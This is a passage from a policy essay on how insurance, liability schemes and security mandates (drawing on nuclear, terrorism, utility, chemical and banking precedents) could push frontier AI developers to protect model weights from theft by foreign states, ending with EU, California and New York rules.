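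Some evidence points the other way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout points out that cyber insurers have stayed profitable through several large incidents, including in 2017, when claims and related costs were only 32.4% of premiums. But he recognises that an insurer can charge the right total in premiums across all its clients without knowing which of them are careful. Profits are evidence that insurers get the total right, but a client has a reason to improve only if its insurer can tell how careful it is.

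With only a handful of frontier developers as clients and billions of dollars at stake, an insurer could afford to send specialists into each company for months, unlike one that covers thousands of retailers. Start-ups such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, and Armilla AI already offer to help insurers judge AI risks. But they would have almost no record of weight thefts to learn from, and a developer might not want an outsider to examine its most sensitive systems.

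### State attacks and the Merck case

Insurers rely on losses being predictable, limited in size and spread across different clients. State attackers undermine all three conditions. They change their methods when defences improve, and one unknown flaw in widely used software could expose several developers at once. Policies have also long excluded war, which no private insurer could afford to cover.

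The NotPetya cyberattack tested how far that exclusion reaches. In June 2017, attackers released a destructive program in Ukraine that spread worldwide and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck. The US and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. Merck's property insurers refused to pay its claim of about $1.4 billion, citing a clause that excluded hostile or warlike action by a government.

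A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The judges held that the clause referred to military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any battlefield. Insurers had seen cyberattacks become common but had not changed the wording. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

The case helped policyholders with old contracts and encouraged insurers to write stricter new ones. Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers sell cover, requires standalone cyber policies that begin or renew on or after March 31, 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies must also explain how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible.

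The Lloyd's rule would not necessarily exclude the theft of model weights, because copying a file does not stop a country from functioning. It is more likely to exclude a later attack that used the stolen model against hospitals or power stations, which is where the external loss would occur. Individual insurers can exclude more than Lloyd's requires. Trout expects existing policies to almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Cyber policies often don't cover the value of stolen trade secrets, so a developer might recover the cost of an investigation but little of its lost profit.

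### AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced broad AI exclusions for some kinds of liability cover. In November the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, released optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

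These exclusions mainly concern what AI products do for paying customers, such as giving false information. But if someone sued a developer over an attack that used its stolen model, that claim would also arise from generative AI, so a broad exclusion could apply to it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. $300 million is less than 1% of the external loss in the worked example.

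The exclusions leave a developer to pay any judgment from its own money, which preserves its reason to be careful. But the developer also loses the inspector who might have found its weaknesses, and the victims of a large theft lose a source of compensation.

### Price-Anderson and the terrorism backstop

Congress has intervened several times when private insurers would not cover a disaster, and two of its schemes could serve as models for AI. Electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory private cover with a limit on liability. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, many insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act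 of 2002 brought insurers back by promising them federal help.

| | Price-Anderson Act | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Private insurance of $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines |
| Who pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $158 million per reactor | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, if the industry's losses exceed $200 million |
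| Limit | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion a year |
| Above the limit | Congress decides | Neither insurers nor the government must pay |
| Charge for the government's promise | None in advance | None in advance, but surcharges on policyholders repay some of the money |

The nuclear scheme seems to have encouraged care. The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, whose inspectors visit each site and add a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout reports that their ratings agree fairly well with those of the government regulator and the industry's safety institute. In 1981 researchers calculated from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and the later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. But the plants also had a strict federal regulator,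 so the insurers were not solely responsible for their safety.

Price-Anderson is also a subsidy, because operators do not pay for harm above the limit. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, nearly 12 times the American limit. Because such accidents are rare, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 per reactor per year. That average is a poor guide to the effect on safety, because an operator's care depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

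There is less reason to think the terrorism backstop improved care. It kept insurance available, but the government charges no upfront premium and offers no discount for safer buildings. The Treasury has never certified an attack under the act, so nobody knows how well it would work. In 2019, Congress extended it through 2027.

Neither scheme would currently cover the theft of model weights. The terrorism act applies to violent or dangerous acts meant to coerce the public or influence the government, so it would not apply to a spy secretly copying a file. A later cyberattack might qualify, since the Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme includes separate cyber insurance policies. Price-Anderson applies only to nuclear accidents and excludes claims arising from an act of war.

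If an AI version of the nuclear pool required four developers each to contribute up to $10 billion after a theft from any of them, each would have a financial reason to press the least secure one to improve. But the pool would also weaken each developer's reason to guard its own weights. In the worked example, a developer that alone owed $40 billion would spend $0.90 billion a year on security, while one that owed only its $10 billion share would spend $0.53 billion. The pool would have to inspect its members closely enough to make up the difference.

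Trout similarly proposes compulsory cover for specified catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because that insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance will repeat the failures of cyber insurance, and they prefer rules that apply before harm occurs.

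Even a well-run pool would charge only for the claims it expected to pay. If most thefts by states never led to a successful lawsuit, a fair premium would be low even if the danger to the public were great. The government could correct this by charging its own premium for catastrophic risks that private insurers will not cover, an idea Trout compares to a tax on pollution. It could base the charge on an inspection of each developer's defences, so a developer would pay for weak security even if nobody discovered a theft.

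## Security mandates for electric utilities, chemical plants and banks

A security mandate sets a minimum level of protection by law. A regulator can punish a firm that falls short before anyone has attacked it, while a court hearing a victim's claim acts only after the harm. American authorities have imposed such mandates on electric utilities, chemical plants and banks. Utilities and chemical companies bear only a small part of the harm from a successful attack. Banks bear much of it, so they help show what a mandate adds when firms already have reasons to be careful.

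### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. An alarm system at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed, so its operators did not see how fast the trouble was growing. Within hours, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The official investigation cited estimates that the blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States alone.

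The utilities lost much less. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand. If all of that had stayed off for a full day, they would have lost about $110 million in sales at that year's average retail price, less than 3% of the lower estimate of the harm.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), traces the rules that now protect electric utilities from hacking back to a 1965 blackout. After the blackout, the industry formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC itself asked Congress for the power to punish those companies, and Congress granted it in 2005. Utilities had good reason to want this, because one careless company can cut off its neighbours' power as well as its own.

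Mandatory cybersecurity standards followed in 2008. Utilities must sort their computer systems by how much damage losing them could do to the grid, check the backgrounds of people with access, and assess new software patches at least every 35 days. Anyone connecting remotely to the more important systems must give a second proof of identity. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen passwords on remote connections that lacked this check.

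Six regional organisations carry out the audits for NERC. They visit the most important grid operators at least every three years, normally with 90 days' notice. Between audits, they rely heavily on companies to report their own violations. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines are far smaller. The largest publicly known fine for breaking the security standards is $10 million, which one company agreed to pay in 2019 for 127 violations. Regulators withheld its name, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy, which earns that much revenue in under four hours. In 2020 regulators stopped publishing even censored accounts of such cases because the details could help attackers. The secrecy also spares utilities embarrassment that might have made them more careful.

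Customers pay for much of the protection. Federal law directs regulators to let utilities recover the prudent cost of meeting the standards through their transmission charges, and a local utility rarely has a competitor to undercut it. Power station owners who sell at market prices have no such guarantee. Cost recovery makes utilities more willing to accept the rules but gives them less reason to find the cheapest way to comply. No good public figure exists for the total cost.

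State hackers have continued to get into American energy companies. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt essential services in a crisis. The group stayed in the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. NERC's standards mainly cover the high-voltage grid and the systems that control it, and leave out most local distribution and ordinary office networks. The intrusions therefore suggest that the rules are too narrow, more than that the protected systems are weak. Nobody has publicly linked a major American blackout to a cyberattack, but that was also true before 2008, so it is weak evidence that the rules work.

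### Chemical plants

More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS estimates that the harm from an attack could range from deaths at the site to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion. In *R Sheet on Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a briefing from the free-market R Street Institute, Dieterle and Zaiac accept that chemical companies lack a full incentive to account for such harm and that federal regulation is appropriate.

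The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, applied to sites that held more than a set amount of any of 322 "chemicals of interest" (Congressional Research Service, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, 2020). The Department of Homeland Security sorted the most dangerous sites into four tiers by risk. By 2023 these sites made up about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. Each had to meet 18 performance standards, on matters such as access control and cybersecurity, but could choose how. For example, a university could lock the building that held the chemicals and leave the rest of its campus open.

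In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated that DHS would need seven to nine years to review some 3,120 of these plans that were still waiting. The department later cleared most of the backlog. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) counted 3,553 compliance inspections between late 2013 and May 2018, only two of which led to orders for corrective action. One of the two sites had described a chain-link fence and a gate alarm in its plan, but inspectors found neither. Separate fines for failing to submit required documents totalled $38,691.88.

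Inspectors found security gaps far more often than the small number of orders suggests. Kelly Murray, who ran the programme at CISA, the DHS agency responsible for it, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that inspectors were visiting about 160 sites a month and finding gaps at more than a third of them. They usually got gaps fixed by working with the site, without a formal order. Murray was urging Congress to renew the programme and had reason to stress its achievements, but the difference between gaps found and orders issued still shows that counting penalties is a poor way to judge a regulator.

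The programme cost much less than DHS had expected. CISA (2023), in an analysis it first released in 2020, compared the 2007 forecast with what sites later did.

| Cost to chemical sites over ten years | 2007 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures, such as fences and alarms | $6,126m | $112m |
| Site security officers' time | $2,322m | $953m |
| Personnel and readiness | $977m | $458m |
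| Online assessments and security plans | $401m | $115m |
| Other | $12m | $45m |
| Total | $9,838m | $1,682m |

The average site spent about $520,000 over the decade, only $35,000 of it on new security measures. The true cost was somewhat higher, because the analysis omits government spending and, as Chemical Facility Security News (2020) noted, seems to omit cybersecurity.

Many sites already had fences and intrusion alarms when the rule took effect, which partly explains the low figure. This is some evidence against the view that firms will not protect the public without a mandate, but CISA could not tell whether the sites had bought them for ordinary business reasons or because they expected the rule. Theft and sabotage also threaten a company's own property, so even a firm with no concern for its neighbours would have had reason to buy some protection.

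DHS claimed that sites had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the programme, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. This could fit the modest spending if many of the added measures were cheap, such as new procedures. But more measures do not necessarily make a site safer, and GAO found in 2018 that DHS was not measuring whether the programme had made sites less vulnerable.

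### What happened when the chemical rules lapsed

Security Boulevard's *CISA Urges Congress to Reauthorize Key Chemical Security Program* (2023) reported that the House of Representatives voted to renew CFATS on July 25, 2023. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired three days after the House vote. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, the industry had wanted to keep the programme because companies had already paid to comply, could plan their budgets around stable rules, and used it to screen their staff.

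Researchers could have used the lapse as a natural experiment by inspecting a sample of high-risk plants before and after it and comparing them with plants the rules had never covered. Nobody seems to have done this. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that CISA had not assessed the effects of ending the programme. CISA can no longer require plants to report their chemicals or admit inspectors. GAO tried to use the old inspection records but judged them unreliable because CISA no longer maintains them properly.

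The effect of the lapse is even harder to isolate because CISA also scaled back its help to plants. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and it cut most of the voluntary site visits it had offered in place of inspections. If plants are now less secure, the cause could be the loss of the rules or of the free advice.

GAO describes no terrorist attack on an American chemical plant since the lapse, but three years is too short a period to show much about whether regulation prevents attacks. If plants would suffer an average of one attack every 50 years without regulation and one every 200 years with it, the chance of three years without an attack would be about 94% for unregulated plants and 98.5% for regulated ones. Counting known thefts would be an even worse way to judge a rule on model weights.

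The clearest loss is the screening of staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves. CISA checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, though being listed doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. The screening cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 per match. Murray estimated that 36,000 people had gone unchecked in the first four months after the lapse and that CISA would probably have found a match among them. At the programme's average rate, a group that size has about a 60% chance of including at least one match.

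Companies wanted screening but had no way to buy it, so weak incentives do not explain the gap. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer screening voluntarily, but DHS rejected the recommendation.

### Banks, examiners and New York's rules

A security failure at a bank can expose millions of customers to fraud and, at worst, spread to other banks. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial regulators to set standards for protecting customers' information. Those standards require banks to assess the risks, adopt a written security programme that their directors approve, test it, and check that suppliers protect the data too.

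The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, keeps teams of examiners working full-time on the largest banks. They can question staff throughout the year and order improvements confidentially, but they do not catch everything. In 2014 hackers took contact details for 76 million households from JPMorgan Chase, reportedly through a server that lacked two-factor authentication. In 2019 a hacker got through a badly configured firewall at Capital One and copied data on about 100 million Americans. The OCC fined Capital One $80 million for moving its systems to the cloud without properly assessing the risks.

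In 2017 New York added stricter rules, known as Part 500, for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. Each company must certify every year whether it complies, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. One of the early penalties followed an incident at Residential Mortgage Services, a home lender. In March 2019 an employee entered a password on a fake web page. The company required a second proof of identity, so each time the intruder logged in, a request appeared on the employee's phone. The employee approved several requests before realising something was wrong and telling the company's technical staff.

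The company shut the intruder out but did not investigate what was in the mailbox, which held loan applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers. It told neither the applicants nor the regulator. New York's examiners discovered the breach during a routine examination in 2020 and found that the company had never done a proper risk assessment. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and improve its security. Without the examination, the applicants might never have learned that their details were exposed.

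Large banks seem to spend heavily on security more because of their own exposure than because of these rules. JPMorgan expected to spend about $250 million on security in 2014. After the breach that year, its chief executive said the figure would probably double within five years, and by 2019 it had more than doubled. In January 2015 Bank of America's chief executive said that security was the only part of the company without a budget limit. Both statements came before Part 500, when the main federal standards had barely changed since 2001. This evidence is not conclusive, because examiners may have pressed the banks in private.

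The law created much of banks' exposure to fraud losses. Under federal rules, a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days loses at most $50, and the bank generally bears the rest. As in the cash-machine cases that Anderson studied, banks protect accounts because they pay when protection fails. This works because customers soon notice missing money and can prove the loss. The victims of a stolen AI model could rarely do either, so lawmakers could not easily copy this arrangement for model weights. They would have to rely more on direct security rules for developers than they do for big banks.

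### RAND's comparison of security programmes

Mitch and colleagues studied the electricity and chemical rules alongside American programmes for nuclear plants, classified information, defence contractors, health records and payment cards. They count seven case studies, though their overview lists an eighth, on cloud companies that serve the government. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI developers.

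The researchers concluded that a programme needs four elements:

- leadership with enough authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- independent checks that firms meet them
- penalties or rewards that make firms take them seriously.

NERC lacked authority before 2005. The health-records programme covers more than a million organisations, yet its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered only 60. Too little performance data is public for Mitch and colleagues to tell which programmes produced the best security, so their evidence is stronger on how to get firms to comply than on how much compliance improves security.

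They then rated four ways of governing AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Ability to limit the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

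The researchers think only mandatory standards could impose state-level protection on every developer of high-risk models. They warn that such standards are "likely to impose the most significant costs and burdens on the industry", and could slow innovation or shut out small companies. These ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who did not weigh the burden against the harm prevented when making them.

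In the earlier worked example, a rule that raised the developer's spending to the social optimum would save society about $2.1 billion a year. The rule would be worth having unless paperwork, delay and lost competition cost more than that.

The study outlines possible penalties, from $100,000 for minor failures to $10 million plus $5 million a day for the worst ones, perhaps capped at 2% of a company's yearly revenue. For a developer earning $50 billion, the cap would be $1 billion. In the worked example, full compliance would cost the developer a net $660 million or so a year, so it would comply if it expected to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the expected fine would be at most $500 million, and violating the rule would be cheaper than complying. The study also proposes a power to suspend models, which is a stronger threat because five days without revenue would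 cost such a developer nearly $700 million.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure and found limited optimism that such measures are feasible. The specialists answered in early 2025, before the security failures and political changes of 2026.

### Compliance without security

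Critics of mandates argue that firms learn to satisfy auditors without becoming harder to attack. Sometimes this happens because nobody checks what firms report. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections, including multifactor authentication. Health regulators found widespread failures when they began to audit organisations that had mostly assessed themselves. These cases support the critics' account of firms' behaviour, but they suggest more inspection as the remedy. The Defense Department now requires independent assessments for many contracts.

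A harder problem is that attackers can breach a firm that has every required measure. In September 2013, auditors certified that the retailer Target met the payment-card standard. About two months later, thieves entered its network and stole 40 million card numbers. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of the scanning tools used to certify merchants missed known weaknesses. At Residential Mortgage Services, the second login check worked as designed, but the employee approved the intruder's requests.

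Rules also fall behind attackers. In January 2023 federal regulators ordered NERC to write a standard for detecting intruders already inside a utility's protected network. The regulators approved the standard in June 2025, and utilities have until at least 2028 to comply. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) describes how inspectors in the chemical programme assessed cybersecurity partly by reviewing policies and interviewing staff. DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years.

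Compliance can also take up time that specialists would otherwise spend on defence. Banking groups told Congress in 2017 that security teams spent about 40% of their time on regulators' overlapping demands. The groups wanted lighter rules, so the figure may be too high. At chemical sites, equipment and other security measures made up only 7% of the programme's cost. Security officers' time made up more than half, which included both guarding the site and paperwork.

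There is some evidence that rules can reduce harm. In a 2011 study, Romanosky and two co-authors compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about data breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, and disclosure laws are a different kind of rule from security mandates, but no similar fall in harm has been measured for NERC's standards or CFATS.

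Regulators can get closer to measuring security by staging attacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests nuclear plants' guards with mock armed raids, normally every three years. Since 2014 the Bank of England has had specialist teams try to break into major banks' live systems using the methods of sophisticated hackers. Mitch and colleagues suggest that testers from the National Security Agency or CISA could do the same at AI developers. A team might try to remove a dummy file the size of the real weights without being noticed. Success would reveal a weakness even if the developer's paperwork was in order. A failed attempt would show only that the developer could stop that team for a few weeks, while a state can keep trying for years.

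### What would carry over to AI

Frontier developers would be much easier to inspect than chemical plants because there are so few of them. CFATS had roughly 100 inspectors for 3,200 sites. The same number would give each of five developers a permanent team of 20, which could follow the work closely, as examiners do at large banks. The asset to protect, the model weights, is also unusually clear. Inspectors would have to trace every copy of the weights, including those at cloud providers, but they would not have to determine which of 322 substances mattered.

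Security rules for AI developers would need to cover more than the servers that hold the model weights. As Volt Typhoon's victims show, an intruder can start in an office network or at a small supplier that the regulations leave out. A developer could meet a narrow standard and still be open to attack through its engineers' laptops.

AI also changes much faster than the grid. A process that takes five years to require a new kind of monitoring would span several generations of models. Mitch and colleagues propose stricter rules for models trained with more computing power, but such a threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities with less. A safer law would fix the goal, such as stopping a given class of attacker, and let a regulator revise the threshold and the required measures every year.

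No settled standard yet defines those measures. RAND did not write its security levels for use in regulation, and California's SB 53, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites as a building block, does not require any particular level. If nobody can yet buy SL5 protection, a law that required it immediately would in effect ban the models it covered. A regulator could start with well-understood measures that inspectors can test, and add requirements for protection against nation-state attackers as the tools become available.

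AI developers can't recover security costs through regulated prices, as utilities can. If a rule bound all American developers, they could raise prices together, and a developer with $50 billion in revenue could cover a $1 billion security bill with a 2% increase if it kept its customers. But some customers would switch to foreign or freely downloadable models. The developer would then bear part of the cost in lost sales, a risk utilities rarely face, and would probably resist the rule more strongly than a utility would.

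An AI regulator would be a target for hackers. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and staff details, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading email in about 100 of its officials' accounts since 2023, and some large banks temporarily stopped sending it information electronically. An AI regulator's records of every frontier developer's known weaknesses would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and taking no copies.

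## Whether firms or governments should pay for defence against foreign states

Even if developers spend too little on security, a government might do no better, and taxpayers might still be the right people to pay. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the "nirvana" approach to policy, in which people compare a flawed market with an ideal government and conclude that the government should intervene. Anyone using the market-failure case to justify intervention has to compare developers' weak incentives with what real officials could achieve.

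### Defence against states as a public good

National defence is the textbook public good. An army that deters an invasion protects everyone in the country, including people who would rather not pay for it, so governments fund armies through taxes.

Part of the defence against foreign spies works in the same way. A government can impose sanctions, expel diplomats and retaliate against the hackers' own networks. A company can't do any of this, and American law forbids it to hack back. A government can also spy on foreign intelligence services to learn which developer they plan to attack, and warning five developers costs hardly more than warning one. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen wants AI companies to receive classified threat assessments, which could include such warnings.

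Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, which tracks state-backed threats, as saying that big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries. Developers have begun hiring from US intelligence agencies in response, but recruits cannot bring current secrets.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold takes the argument furthest. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask companies to defend themselves against a determined state. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated but treat the most dangerous ones as state secrets, with security clearances for staff and government audits of data centres. He calls the spending a "strategic co-investment" by the government, so taxpayers would pay part of the cost.

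American nuclear regulators accepted a similar argument in the 1960s, when they rejected an objector's demand that a Florida utility protect its planned reactors against an attack from Cuba. Their rules still don't require nuclear operators to defend their plants against an enemy of the United States, though operators must keep out armed saboteurs.

However, a utility could have done little to stop a missile, while a spy who copies model weights has to get past passwords, staff and network connections that the developer or its suppliers control. The public-good argument is therefore a good reason for taxpayers to fund intelligence and deterrence, but a weaker reason for them to fund encryption and guards on a developer's premises.

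### The developer as the cheapest cost avoider

The argument for making developers pay is that they create the target, profit from it and can protect it more cheaply than anyone else. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase warned against relying only on who created the problem. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery began to disturb the doctor next door only after the doctor built a consulting room against the shared wall. Coase argued that if neighbours can bargain cheaply, they will settle on the least expensive solution whichever of them the law favours, so the law decides only who pays for it.

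The hospitals and utilities that a stolen model might harm cannot bargain with its developer, because there are too many of them and none knows whether it will be a victim. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that in such cases the law should put the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the worked example, the developer could spend an extra $0.96 billion a year and spare outsiders about $2.75 billion in expected losses. Potential victims could hardly prevent those losses as cheaply, since each would have to strengthen its own systems against an attack it could not foresee.

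Under Calabresi's test, the responsible party depends on the measure. The developer can delete spare copies of the weights and limit who can read them more cheaply than anyone else. The government can find out most cheaply whether a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. Chip makers are best placed to build hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use.

Anne Neuberger's view that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" is compatible with Rosen's, because developers can fix much of their own security but cannot produce classified intelligence.

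Coase's reasoning also suggests that the government could bargain on the public's behalf, since it would be dealing with only a few developers. Meeting the socially optimal level of security would leave the developer in the worked example about $0.66 billion a year worse off, so an offer of $0.8 billion should persuade it. But a developer that expected such an offer would have a reason to keep its security poor until it was paid.

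### Four remedies compared

Under a charge on insecurity, inspectors would estimate each developer's risk of theft, and the government would bill the developer for the expected harm to outsiders. A mandate would require a minimum level of protection. A research subsidy would pay for security tools that any developer could use. With direct provision, the government would run secure data centres and let developers work inside them.

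| Remedy | Who pays | What the state must know | Effect on speed | Effect on smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on insecurity | Developers | Each developer's risk and the harm a theft would do | Developers can choose the least disruptive measures | Light if their models are less dangerous |
| Mandate | Developers, and customers through prices | What level to require and how to test it | Slow if the rules prescribe methods | Heavy, because many costs are fixed |
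| Research subsidy | Taxpayers | Which projects are promising | Could reduce delays | Helpful if the tools are shared |
| Direct provision | Taxpayers | How to secure AI research and keep it productive | Probably the slowest | Depends on who gets a place |

The table below uses the worked example to roughly estimate these differences. The developer's cost includes its own expected loss from theft. The figures assume that subsidised research doubles the protection each dollar buys, that the government spends money as effectively as the developer, and that inspection is free.

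| Remedy | Developer's yearly cost | Government's yearly cost | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.79bn | $0 | 4.5% |
| Charge on insecurity | $2.73bn | Receives $1.27bn | 1.4% |
| Mandate | $1.46bn | $0 | 1.4% |
| Research subsidy | $0.58bn | The cost of the research | 3.2% |
| Direct provision | $0.14bn | $1.31bn | 1.4% |

The best economic reason for making developers pay is that it discourages them from building models that cost society more than they are worth. The charge, the mandate and direct provision all produce the same security, but they affect the decision to build differently. Suppose a model would earn $2 billion a year before these costs. Guarding it and bearing the remaining losses would cost society $2.73 billion, so the model is not worth having unless its users gain much more than they pay. A developer facing the charge would abandon it, while one facing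 only the mandate, or using free government data centres, would go ahead.

But the charge would be the hardest remedy to run. A one-point error in the estimated risk would change the developer's bill by $900 million a year, and experts disagree widely about what state attackers can do. Under a mandate, the government would only have to judge whether a developer passes. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) found that a fixed requirement tends to work better than a charge when the harm rises steeply as firms fall short. That may be true of defence against states, where one remaining gap can make the other protections useless.

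A research subsidy cannot replace the other remedies, because better tools do not make a developer account for harm to outsiders. With the improved tools in the example, the optimal level of risk for society would be 1%, but the developer would still accept 3.2%. The research would save society about $1.4 billion a year for each developer that used it, but the developer only about $0.2 billion. Developers would therefore fund too little of this research, which is a strong argument for public funding.

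Jeffrey Ladish gave a much higher estimate of the cost of the strongest protection in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, thought that existing incentives might lead some companies to reach SL3 or even SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's view that the research might take five years. Any company that paid this alone would fall behind its competitors, so he favoured a partnership between government and industry. AI companies' budgets are far larger now, so fixed costs such as research would take a smaller share.

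Direct provision would make sense if the government were much better than companies at keeping secrets, but its record is poor. Ladish's examples include China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors, and of 22 million records from the federal personnel office. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that, more recently, officials suspect hackers tied to China of getting into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Agencies with strong reasons to protect their secrets can still be breached, so moving model weights into government hands would not necessarily make the weights safe.

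The remedies also work together. Publicly funded tools would make a mandate cheaper to meet, and classified briefings would tell developers which attackers to prepare for. Developers could still pay for their own guards, vetting and computers, so the price of running a dangerous model would include the cost of protecting it.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to protect the most capable general-purpose models adequately against cyberattack. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion.

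Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as copied by the Future of Life Institute, each company that signs must define which attackers its defences against theft should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". This wording does not name foreign states, but a company that expects states to attack would seem to have to include them, and Anthropic told investors that its weights are targets for state-sponsored theft. However, each company writes its own goal, so the code may protect against states only if the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, insists on it.

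The code specifies methods in more detail. Companies must keep a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and check the backgrounds of people who might gain access. They can substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. The code requires confidential computing and outside security reviews only "as appropriate". A company must explain its defences to the AI Office, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study of model weights.

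The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This is sensible because stealing the less capable model would add little danger.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

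"Unreleased" most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, so the duty probably covers models that customers can use only through a paid service. Outsiders include foreign spies, but the law sets no required level of protection, so a developer could satisfy this part of the law by accurately describing defences that stop only criminals.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The stronger earlier version required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The amended law instead uses California's wording, which requires developers to describe their practices and then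 follow them.

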